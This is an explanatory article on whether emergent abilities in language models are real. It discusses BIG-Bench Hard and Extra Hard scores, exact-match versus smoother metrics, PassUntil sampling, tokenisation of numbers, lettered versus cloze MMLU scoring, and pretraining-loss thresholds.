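In **Web of lies**, the model reads a chain of claims, such as one person saying that another tells the truth, and must decide whether the last person is truthful. Each person's truthfulness depends on the previous person's, so the task, like the shuffled-objects task, suits a model that writes out its steps.

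**Navigate** scores rose without a larger model or written steps in the prompts. Tay and colleagues raised the largest PaLM's score from 55.3 percent, near chance, to 67.0 percent with their brief extra training on a mixture of objectives.

**Formal fallacies**, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, was harder to improve. *Reprompting* (2023) lists it among the tasks on which a chain of thought gave little or inconsistent improvement. Some flat tasks evidently needed more than the chance to write out intermediate steps.

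In **Checkmate in one**, the model must find the chess move that ends the game immediately. No model in the 2022 lists beat guessing, but a related task, tracking the state of a chess game, was among the 58 whose scores rose smoothly with model size. Larger models apparently got better at following the pieces but still could not find the winning move.

The original answer-only curves are now hard to extend. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought, but some models were very hard to stop from reasoning at length on some tests. If more than 5 percent of answers broke the rule against reasoning, the researchers repeated the test with a fixed answer format.

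Small models can now do much better than guessing on difficult questions without writing out any steps. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, scores most of BIG-Bench Hard by checking which answer option gets the highest probability from the model, so the model writes no steps. Its scale runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports a score of 34.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. That score is an average that includes many tasks that were never flat.

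### The harder replacement

Once models were scoring close to the maximum on BIG-Bench Hard, Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each task with a harder one that calls on similar skills. The new questions are about six times as long on average. The team made each task harder until two Google models both scored below 70 percent on it. Low scores are therefore partly a result of the design, so they can't be used as a second base rate to compare with 42 out of 87.

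The table gives early 2025 scores, in percent, on the replacements for the six tasks that were flat in 2022. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, while DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

| Flat task in 2022 | Harder replacement | Guessing | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 0.0 | 5.5 | 46.5 | 73.0 |
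| Formal fallacies | Zebra puzzles (logic puzzles with clues) | 15.4 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 67.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Longer version | 14.3 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 49.5 |
| Navigate | Spatial reasoning | 5.2 | 14.0 | 37.0 | 48.5 |
| Web of lies | Longer chains, some people's honesty unknown | 5.5 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 43.0 |
| Salient translation errors | Puzzles in an unfamiliar language | 0.0 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

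GPT-4o again scored at chance on shuffled objects, while the reasoning model o3-mini got about half the questions right. A researcher who had tested only general-purpose models could have plotted another flat curve and concluded that the transformer architecture was the limit.

DeepSeek R1's scores on shuffled objects and zebra puzzles are below guessing. Kazemi and colleagues found that such scores mostly occur when a model can't finish within the length of text it can usefully produce, and its output then degenerates without ever reaching an answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports how often open models fail this way. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 19.1 percent on the whole benchmark, but 58.3 percent of its responses contained no answer the scoring program could extract. It was right on about 46 percent of the rest. Llama-3.3 70B scored 20.3 percent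 and almost always gave an answer, so only about 21 percent of its answers were right. The questions GPT-OSS answered were probably easier than average, but the two models' similar scores still have different causes.

The benchmark's headline number magnifies such failures. It is a harmonic mean of the task scores, with 1 added to each so that a zero doesn't break the formula:

H = 23 / (1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(a₂₃ + 1))

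where a₁ to a₂₃ are the scores on the 23 tasks. DeepSeek R1 answered 34.9 percent of all questions correctly, but its harmonic mean is only 6.8. Two tasks on which it scored zero make up more than half of the sum in the denominator. With 10 percent on each of those two, its headline score would have been about 15. The best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8 and o3-mini one of 44.8.

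Models with around 7 billion parameters were close to guessing overall. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that training one on automatically generated reasoning tasks raised its accuracy by about 27 percent in relative terms, to 14.29 percent. The model's size didn't change, so some of the shortfall came from training, even near the bottom of the scale.

These results are old for this field, and current frontier models may score much higher than o3-mini did. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes the strongest reasoning models' scores as modest, though as background to its own experiments.

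The early 2025 scores show more clearly which kinds of task benefit from long written reasoning. From GPT-4o to o3-mini, accuracy rose from 6.5 to 90 percent on counting objects in a long list and from zero to 68.5 percent on finding meeting times in several calendars. Accuracy stayed at 54 percent on questions about causes, and fell from 23 to 16 percent on choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon and from 38.5 to 24 percent on recognising sarcasm. Kazemi and colleagues saw a similar but less clear pattern when they compared a larger Gemini model with a smaller one, with the smallest gains on humour, common sense and causation.

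The sarcasm scores understate accuracy on individual posts, because each question covers three posts and counts as correct only if all three answers are right. If errors on the three posts are independent, GPT-4o's 38.5 percent corresponds to about 73 percent on each post, and o3-mini's 24 percent to about 62. Extra reasoning may have done so little on this task because there is no procedure for recognizing sarcasm that a model can carry out line by line, as there is for counting objects or following a series of switches.

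## Addition and word unscrambling: jumps made by the metric and the tokeniser

Addition follows a simple step-by-step procedure, yet most GPT-3 models almost never got a three-digit sum right. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 became able to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- or five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. These jumps are among the best-known examples of emergent abilities, and critics have examined them closely. The scoring method can hide steady improvement in small models, and the tokeniser can make an easy task hard for them.

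### Where the jumps came

BIG-bench's arithmetic test covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA's score rose at 68 billion parameters. Scores on word unscrambling, where the model has to recover a word from its shuffled letters, jumped at about the same model sizes.

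Compute alone doesn't explain these thresholds. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and a 29-billion-parameter LaMDA each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, but only the GPT-3 model could do the arithmetic. How the model produces its answer also matters. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. Writing out the steps began to help at about 40 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of the size of the largest GPT-3.

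### How exact match bends a smooth curve

The usual score for arithmetic is exact match, which gives one point if the model's answer is identical to the right one and zero otherwise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this rule can make smooth progress look like a jump.

Their argument starts from the finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with constants c and a:

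loss = (c / N)ᵃ

If p is the probability that the model gives to the right token, then

p = exp(−loss)

and p rises smoothly towards 1. The chances multiply over an answer of L tokens just as they do over a chain of reasoning steps, so if errors are independent,

exact match ≈ pᴸ

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
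|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

The model gets one more token right on average with each row, but exact match rises by 14 points between the first and second rows and by 42 points between the second and third. When p is low, improvements barely change exact match. At a p of 0.25, exact match is 0.1 percent, so a model would more often than not get every question wrong on a 500-question test.

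The last column approximates token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the model's answer. The expected distance is about L × (1 − p). This is linear in p, so a smooth improvement in p also looks smooth on this metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. If errors tend to fall in the same answers, exact match will be higher than pᴸ. L also counts tokens, not digits, and GPT-3's tokeniser often packs two or three digits into one token. A five-digit sum is probably two or three tokens long, and if L is 2, a p of 0.5 gives 25 percent. But a three-digit token is right only if all three digits are right, so p itself may stay low over a long stretch of model growth and then climb.

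### Rescoring the same answers

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump, but the models improved steadily with size when the same answers were scored by token edit distance.

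They then generated many more test questions and went back to exact match. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts. This result is the stronger of the two because it keeps the original metric and shows that some of the zeros came from testing on too few questions.

The claim of steady improvement is based on only four model sizes, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that reproduces the plots, disputes the claim in their captions that the jumps "evaporate".

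Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-bench as a whole. If jumps come from the metric, they should cluster under a few metrics. To find jumps automatically, the researchers divided the range between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in results between neighbouring model sizes. This score was high for at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. Of the tasks that Jason Wei had hand-labelled as emergent, more than 92 percent used either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

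Neither count is decisive. The 2025 survey calls the cutoff of 100 for a high value stringent, since the full range had to be a hundred times the typical step. The 92 percent depends partly on how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that searching so many combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

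Multiple-choice accuracy hides progress in a different way from exact match. If a model raises the probability of the right answer to a two-choice question from 0.30 to 0.45, it still scores zero because the wrong answer remains more probable. Its Brier score, which for two choices is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, improves from 0.49 to 0.30. When Schaeffer and colleagues used Brier scores on tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump in multiple-choice accuracy, the jump disappeared.

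The Brier score can also improve while a model is still guessing. On two-choice questions, a model that picks at random with complete certainty averages 0.5, while one that gives each answer a probability of one half gets 0.25. Larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues studied, so part of the smooth improvement may reflect lower confidence rather than any progress on the task.

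In a last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the count jumped at a certain size. They got similar jumps from networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show how many published jumps arose this way. The researchers say only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages.

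### Loss while accuracy is still at chance

In LaMDA models of up to about 27 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues found that loss fell on six emergent tasks while accuracy was still near chance. On three of the tasks, the model writes out an answer: modified arithmetic, word unscrambling, and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. On word unscrambling, the small models had an error rate of nearly 100 percent while the probability they gave to the right word was rising.

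This result supports the view that accuracy hides progress, but on the three written tasks, Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss at the model size where the score began to rise. That counts against the simplest version of the view, the argument from pᴸ, in which loss follows one smooth power law and the metric alone makes the score bend. If loss itself starts to fall faster at the threshold, something in the models is changing there too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length introduction, still says that measures such as cross-entropy loss follow a smooth and predictable power law across scales. This is a fair description of average loss over ordinary text, but loss on a single task can bend.

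### Replies to the mirage argument

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts the critics' point that some jumps look smooth under another metric, but replies that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. Token edit distance is also a slightly odd measure of closeness, since if each digit is a token, it rates 98 and 37 as equally close to 38.

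He also points out that some jumps survive a change of metric. Wei and colleagues had plotted results for three written BIG-bench tasks on every available metric that gives partial credit, and the scores rose sharply at the same model size on all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a metric can give partial credit without being smooth. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare overlapping runs of words, and in simulations both drop steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it looks for matching runs of four words. The objection doesn't obviously apply to BLEURT, a third metric in those plots, which uses a trained network to judge how similar two texts are.

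Scores on multiple-choice tasks also jump, although these tasks have no long answers in which small errors could multiply. The Brier score example shows how a threshold at one half could produce a jump, but only on a single question. If the questions in a test differ in difficulty, a growing model should cross the threshold on them at different sizes, so average accuracy should climb gradually. For the average to rise sharply, the model must cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size, which the choice of metric doesn't explain.

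The most practical reply is that the smooth curves hadn't helped anyone predict the jumps. Wei says a substitute metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it on small models to forecast a large model's exact-match score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The loss curves in his own survey showed progress but not where accuracy would rise sharply. *Emergent abilities and grokking* suggests that this difficulty is to be expected because many real tasks require a series of steps to all succeed, and nobody may know what those steps are until someone has solved the task. Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, researchers might therefore not know which new tasks it will solve. Other researchers have since plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size and still found thresholds.

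### Counting very rare successes

A test with 500 questions can't detect a success rate of one in ten thousand. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, solved this problem by asking each question many times, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities so that the answers could differ. In their method, PassUntil, they keep sampling answers until r of them are right, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K answers, the estimated pass rate is r/K. With r = 1, a first success on the 20,000th attempt gives an estimate of 0.005 percent. To limit computation, they stopped trying a question after about 100,000 attempts.

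They trained two series of transformers, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. If loss on each token follows a power law, the pass rate should be about

pass rate ≈ exp(−b / Nᵃ)

This is the formula for exact match again, with the length of the answer included in the constant b. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

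log(−log(pass rate)) = log b − a × log N

A longer answer makes b larger, which shifts the line but keeps it straight. If the answer doubles in length, a model needs 2^(1/a) times as many parameters to reach the same pass rate, or four times as many if a is 0.5. The formula therefore predicts that sums with more digits will need larger models, as they did with GPT-3.

Hu and colleagues fitted curves to results from their models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, then used the curves to predict the largest model's pass rates on writing short programs (HumanEval), working out dates, and naming a film from a row of emojis.

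| Task | Training text | Predicted pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | mixed | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Dates | mixed | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Films from emojis | mixed | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first prediction was off by only 0.05 percent, the paper's headline figure, and the last by 19 percent. All four extended to only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the fit, so they don't show that anyone could have foreseen GPT-3's arithmetic from models a hundred times smaller. Still, the film task is on Wei and colleagues' list of tasks where performance rose above chance only with PaLM, and PassUntil measured progress on a version of it in models less than a twentieth the size of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

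Some questions were so hard that the small models never passed them. For these, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the right answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relationship between loss and pass rate on easier questions. This is close to the forecast that Wei had asked for, but it works only because PassUntil provides measured pass rates to calibrate the loss.

Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow an unusual pattern, such as a strange date format, that the model has to copy. On five of them, the pass rate still accelerated relative to the straight line as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts, so the early part of the curve was missing.

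Multiplying steps can't produce this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step in a task follows the straight-line law, the whole task either follows it too or improves more slowly. Improvement comes mainly from the easy steps at first, and the hardest step limits it later. They suggest that a model may contain several circuits (groups of weights that work together) able to do the task, and that it succeeds when the best of them does. A circuit that starts out poor but improves quickly with size would eventually become the best one, and improvement would speed up. A two-circuit curve fit the data better than a straight line, but it also has more adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial.

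PassUntil can help interpret a flat curve when the model has to write its answer. A pass rate that climbs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be hard to reconcile with an architectural ceiling, even though the score on an ordinary test would stay at zero. But lucky guesses can also produce pass rates this low. A random four-digit answer to a sum will be right about once in 9,000 attempts. For this reason, Hu and colleagues removed film titles that are common words, such as "it". The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests like Word in Context, because correct guesses swamp the small gains it is meant to detect.

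### Numbers and words in chunks

Short tests and strict scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but they don't explain why small models were so bad at sums. GPT-3's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur together, regardless of place value. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes how the version made for GPT-2, which GPT-3 also uses, turns many two- and three-digit numbers into single tokens and splits four-digit numbers irregularly.

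The model receives only the identity of each token. Hu and colleagues give an example from GPT-4's vocabulary, where the text "123" can be token 4513, tokens 717 and 18, or tokens 16, 17 and 18. Nothing about token 4513 shows that it stands for a 1, a 2 and a 3. The model has to infer this from how the token appears in training text, and do the same for hundreds of other number tokens, before it can add digit by digit. Word unscrambling is difficult for the same reason, because the task is about letters and the tokens don't show their letters.

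Gwern (2020), an independent writer with early access to GPT-3, reported in the essay *GPT 3* that this encoding damaged the model's performance on various tasks. Arithmetic improved greatly when he wrote the numbers with commas. He predicted the same year that input in single characters or digits would make the curves for arithmetic and unscrambling much smoother, and would let much smaller models match the largest GPT-3. On his account, performance jumps when a model has memorised enough of the chunks to infer the characters they stand for, after which the task itself is easy.

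Commas probably help because they divide a number into groups counted from the right. For 9512 + 1604 = 11116, a tokeniser that takes three digits at a time from the left splits the inputs into 951|2 and 160|4 and the answer into 111|16. The first chunk of each input covers thousands to tens, but the first chunk of the answer covers ten-thousands to hundreds. Counting from the right gives 9|512, 1|604 and 11|116, so the chunks line up. *Tokenization counts* (2024) compared the two directions in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which normally split numbers from the left, and found that splitting from the left produced characteristic patterns of error.

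That comparison used finished models. The paper says that the "gold experiment" would be to train one architecture on the same data with different number tokens. Several groups have done this with small models:

- *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained GPT-2 models on addition and found that spaces between digits, which force the tokeniser to treat every digit alike, were important for learning it. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary text also helped.
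- *Number Cookbook* (2024) compared tokens of one, two and three digits in models with 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters. The three-digit tokeniser did poorly, both on numbers like those in training and on others. With a larger model, it showed some success on longer numbers for the first time but remained behind the others.
- *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) trained small models on 30 million examples of each task, and single-digit tokens consistently beat chunks of up to three digits.

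These results support Gwern's claim that smaller models can do arithmetic if the encoding exposes the digits. The three-digit tokeniser's late start on longer numbers also looks like a size threshold caused by the encoding. *Number Cookbook* found that randomly splitting three-digit chunks during training, one of the remedies Gwern had proposed, improved the 0.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on lengths seen in training. Three model sizes are too few to show whether the curves are smoother, as he predicted. All of this evidence is about numbers, so the tokeniser account of word unscrambling remains plausible but much less tested.

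The 2025 study also tried BitTokens, which represent a whole number as one token with a vector built from the number's binary form. These did best on comparing numbers and on single calculations, which suggests that the network needs access to the digits in some form, but that each digit doesn't need its own token. However, models that wrote their answers in several tokens did better at finding the mean of several numbers. A model that writes its answer as a single token has to compute the whole answer in one forward pass.

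Part of the tokeniser's effect may therefore come from how the model writes numbers rather than how it reads them. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tested the two separately by training identical four-layer transformers on three-digit addition. It encoded numbers with either one token per digit or one per number, and varied the encoding of the question and the answer independently. Most of the difference in performance came from the answer side. A model that writes digit by digit gets a separate correction for each digit during training, and a separate forward pass to compute each one. Gwern's explanation, that tokenisation hides the digits in the question from the model, would then account for only part of the effect.

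Developers have since moved away from irregular chunks. PaLM and the first LLaMA models used single digits, while Llama 3 uses a fixed three-digit scheme, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers who reuse the GPT-2 tokeniser still get irregular chunks. In the 2026 experiments with tiny transformers, accuracy collapsed when the numbers reached four digits, the length at which the tokeniser starts to split them irregularly. The paper on these experiments names this as a plausible cause and recommends repeating the work with digit-level tokens. The experiments used only one seed, so an unlucky training run could also explain the collapse.

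## Exam questions: a ceiling claimed for small models

Strict scoring can hide progress on long answers, but some flat curves come from tests where the whole answer is one letter. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of 57 multiple-choice exams in subjects such as mathematics, history and law. Its test set has 14,042 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

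In January 2024, Javier Marín tested two families of left-to-right transformers on the mathematics questions: seven OPT models from Meta, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and five Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion. He published the results in October 2025 as *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*. Accuracy stayed at 19 to 20 percent at every size, while loss fell by 31 percent. On simple arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 percent over the same range of model sizes.

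Marín calls the flat result a capability ceiling. He advises users of these models not to expect much gain from going beyond one or two billion parameters on tasks that depend on knowledge. He leaves open whether the architecture is responsible.

The MMLU scores are flat from the smallest model upwards, so they don't show a limit at one or two billion parameters. It is also doubtful that these questions mainly test knowledge. For example, one high school mathematics question asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80 percent. A model that immediately answers with a letter has to do that calculation in a single forward pass.

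### Scores below guessing

Marín tested his models on 250 questions. At a score of 20 percent, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so each of his models individually scores about two standard errors below chance. He takes the low scores as a sign that the models are biased towards wrong answers.

A simpler explanation is that the models kept choosing the same letter. The OPT scores ranged only from 19.2 to 20.4 percent, or 48 to 51 right answers out of 250. If seven models guessed independently, the best and worst would typically differ by about 7 points. Models that always answer C would all get the same score, equal to the share of questions whose answer is C. In about one in six random samples of 250 questions, at least one of the four letters is the right answer 20 percent of the time or less.

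Other small models have behaved the same way. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) reports MMLU scores for 435 small models on 2,000 questions. Every score was within five questions of 24.2 percent, because the letter with the highest probability never changed. The probabilities differed from model to model, but accuracy measured only which letter the models preferred.

The fall in loss doesn't show that the OPT models became confidently wrong, though Marín suggests it does. Loss on the right answers fell from 3.1 to 2.1, so the typical probability of a right answer rose from about 4.5 percent to 12 percent. If the answer is a letter, a model that divides its probability evenly among A, B, C and D has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and even the largest models had a higher loss than that. All of the improvement could have come from learning that one of four letters should come next, with no progress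 on the mathematics.

Marín also swapped attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) between two OPT models, and accuracy collapsed. He acknowledges that models of different sizes may simply be incompatible. Before the swap, the two models scored 50.0 and 43.8 percent on MMLU, more than twice their scores in the main experiment, and he doesn't explain the difference. The figures match 8 and 7 right answers out of 16, so this part of the study probably used very few questions.

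### Knowing the answer but not its letter

In the usual MMLU format, the prompt labels the options A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) illustrates the difficulty of this format with an easy question: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The options are yellow, grey, blue and pink. A model must work out that the answer is yellow and then connect yellow with the letter A. Robinson and Wingate, who studied this second step, named it symbol binding.

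Cloze scoring, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) describes it, avoids the step by leaving the lettered list out of the prompt. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU both by letter and by the text of the answer:

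| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

On the full test, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 percent is well above guessing. Scoring by letter hid nearly all of that margin. The two smaller models' letter scores alone would have given a flat curve.

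Lieberum and colleagues then made up multiple-choice questions that required no knowledge. The model only had to find the option containing a given random token and name its letter. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters still did no better than guessing, but the one with 70 billion succeeded.

The researchers also examined how the largest model picks the letter. Out of several thousand components, 45 made most of the direct contribution to choosing the right letter. Some of these were attention heads (units that copy information from one token to another) that attend to the right option's label and raise its probability. The heads seem to find the label using something like "the nth item in a list", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

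The ability is absent at 7 billion parameters and present at 70 billion, which looks like a phase change. But Lieberum and colleagues think a large model was needed mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard for a neural network. If they are right, a small model could learn to name the letter of the correct answer from more examples of the format.

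Answer format can't account for the whole gap between small and large models. When scored on the text of the answers instead of their letters, the 7-billion-parameter model was still 33 points behind the 70-billion one, so it also lacked most of the knowledge. For OPT and Pythia, cloze scoring would be an easy way to check whether lettered answers led to scores that understated the models' knowledge.

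### How much training the models had

The first models to beat guessing on MMLU took much more compute to train than OPT or Pythia. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average across the subjects. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

The rule for training compute, 6 × N × D, shows where the OPT and Pythia models fall. With 300 billion training tokens, the number used for GPT-3, a 30-billion-parameter model takes

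6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 5.4 × 10²² operations

If OPT-30B trained on about that much text, it used less than a fifth of the compute at the lower end of the successful range. It would have needed about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach that range. Wu and Lo's compute figure for the smallest Pythia model implies about 300 billion tokens, and all the Pythia models trained on the same data. The largest one in Marín's study therefore used about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the level at which the earlier models still scored at about chance.

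So the phase-change explanation also predicts flat scores for nearly all of these models. Its prediction for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model is less clear, because other model families began to improve with less compute than GPT-3 did. Wu and Lo compared 56 models on MMLU, including OPT and Pythia, and placed the start of the sharp rise at about 3.2 × 10²² operations. OPT-30B may have been slightly past that point, but one model near a threshold, tested on 250 mathematics questions, is little evidence for a ceiling.

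### The same model with more text

A better test would fix the architecture and number of parameters and vary only the amount of training. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 transformers with the same architecture, tokeniser and mixture of English and Chinese text.

In the three longest runs, models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion trained on 2.5 trillion. The researchers tested saved copies of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters from scratch, on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens.

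All 28 of the shorter runs finished with MMLU scores near chance. In the long runs, models of all three sizes started at chance and later rose above it. The table compares some of these results with the earlier ones, with compute calculated by the same rule where the sources don't give it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 500 billion | 4.5 × 10²¹ | near guessing |
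| Du and colleagues | 6 billion | 250 billion | 9 × 10²¹ | near guessing |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | near guessing |
| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² | above guessing |
| OPT | 30 billion | 300 billion (assumed) | 5.4 × 10²² | 19–20% (mathematics only) |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | above guessing |

The two models with 1.5 billion parameters have the same number of layers and the same width. Training one of them on six times as much text was enough to raise its score above chance, so neither the architecture nor the size had imposed a ceiling on MMLU as a whole. That model has one twentieth of OPT-30B's parameters and probably took about half as much compute to train. Similarly, Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, and they credit its larger and better-filtered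 training set.

These results are averages over all 57 subjects, and mathematics could be slower to improve. Du and colleagues did see the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, although there the models wrote out their steps. A narrower version of Marín's practical advice still holds, which is that switching to a larger OPT or Pythia model trained on no more text is a poor way to improve these scores.

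### A threshold in loss

Du and colleagues propose measuring scale by pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, because it reflects both model size and the amount of text. They tested their models on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores on a dataset against pretraining loss, the points for models of different sizes fell on the same curve, but for most tasks they fell on separate curves when plotted against training compute.

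On eight of the datasets, which cover trivia, everyday situations, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, in both languages, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

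The shared threshold suggests that choosing letters was not the only obstacle for these models. Answers on GSM8K are written numbers, yet scores began to rise at about the same loss as on MMLU. The reading comprehension test RACE uses a prompt similar to MMLU's, but its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues think RACE is easier because each question comes with an article that contains the answer.

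The choice of metric doesn't explain the threshold either. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability given to the right option, and that probability also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve just because a model becomes less certain. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75 (lower is better), and no model did better than that before the threshold.

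Du and colleagues apply the same check to four BIG-bench tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had used Brier scores to make the jumps disappear. They suspect the published figures are divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model on each task did better than giving every option equal probability, and the jumps are still there. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* likewise found that differences in MMLU performance between training runs remain abrupt under a continuous measure.

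A threshold in loss can be converted into a threshold in size. For a fixed number of training tokens, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)ᵃ

where N₀ and a are constants and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If an ability appears when loss falls below η, the size required is

N* = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/a)

This formula allows for a ceiling that architecture doesn't cause. Suppose η is 2.2, a is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss 0.4 above L∞. If L∞ is 2.0, reaching η means halving that excess, which takes about 10 billion parameters. If L∞ is 2.1, it takes about 100 billion. If L∞ is 2.2 or more, no size is enough. Since L∞ should be higher when there is less text to learn from, a family of models trained on too few tokens could stay at guessing level at every size, even though the same architecture would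 succeed with more text.

Comparing the losses of OPT and Pythia with 2.2 can't show whether either had crossed the threshold, because loss depends on the tokeniser and the training text, which differ between model families. Du and colleagues did find that, on other tasks, scores from Pythia models of different sizes fall on one curve when plotted against loss on a common text. Even the largest Pythia model had scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not bring further thresholds.

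### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo found opposite trends on easy and hard MMLU questions even before the threshold, where the average score is flat. They divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each question as −(p − 1)², where p is the probability a model gives to the right option divided by the total it gives to all four. A model scores 0 if it puts all of that total on the right option, and −0.56 if it divides it evenly among the four.

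Two of their examples show the probability that Pythia models of different sizes gave to the right answer:

| Question | Right answer | 70 million | 160 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these is made from cacao seeds? | chocolate | 37% | 71% | 32% |
| Which features do all fresh impact craters share? | ejecta and raised rims only | 17% | 2% | 14% |

The first question is from the easiest group (an inverted U before the final rise) and the second is from the hardest (a U).

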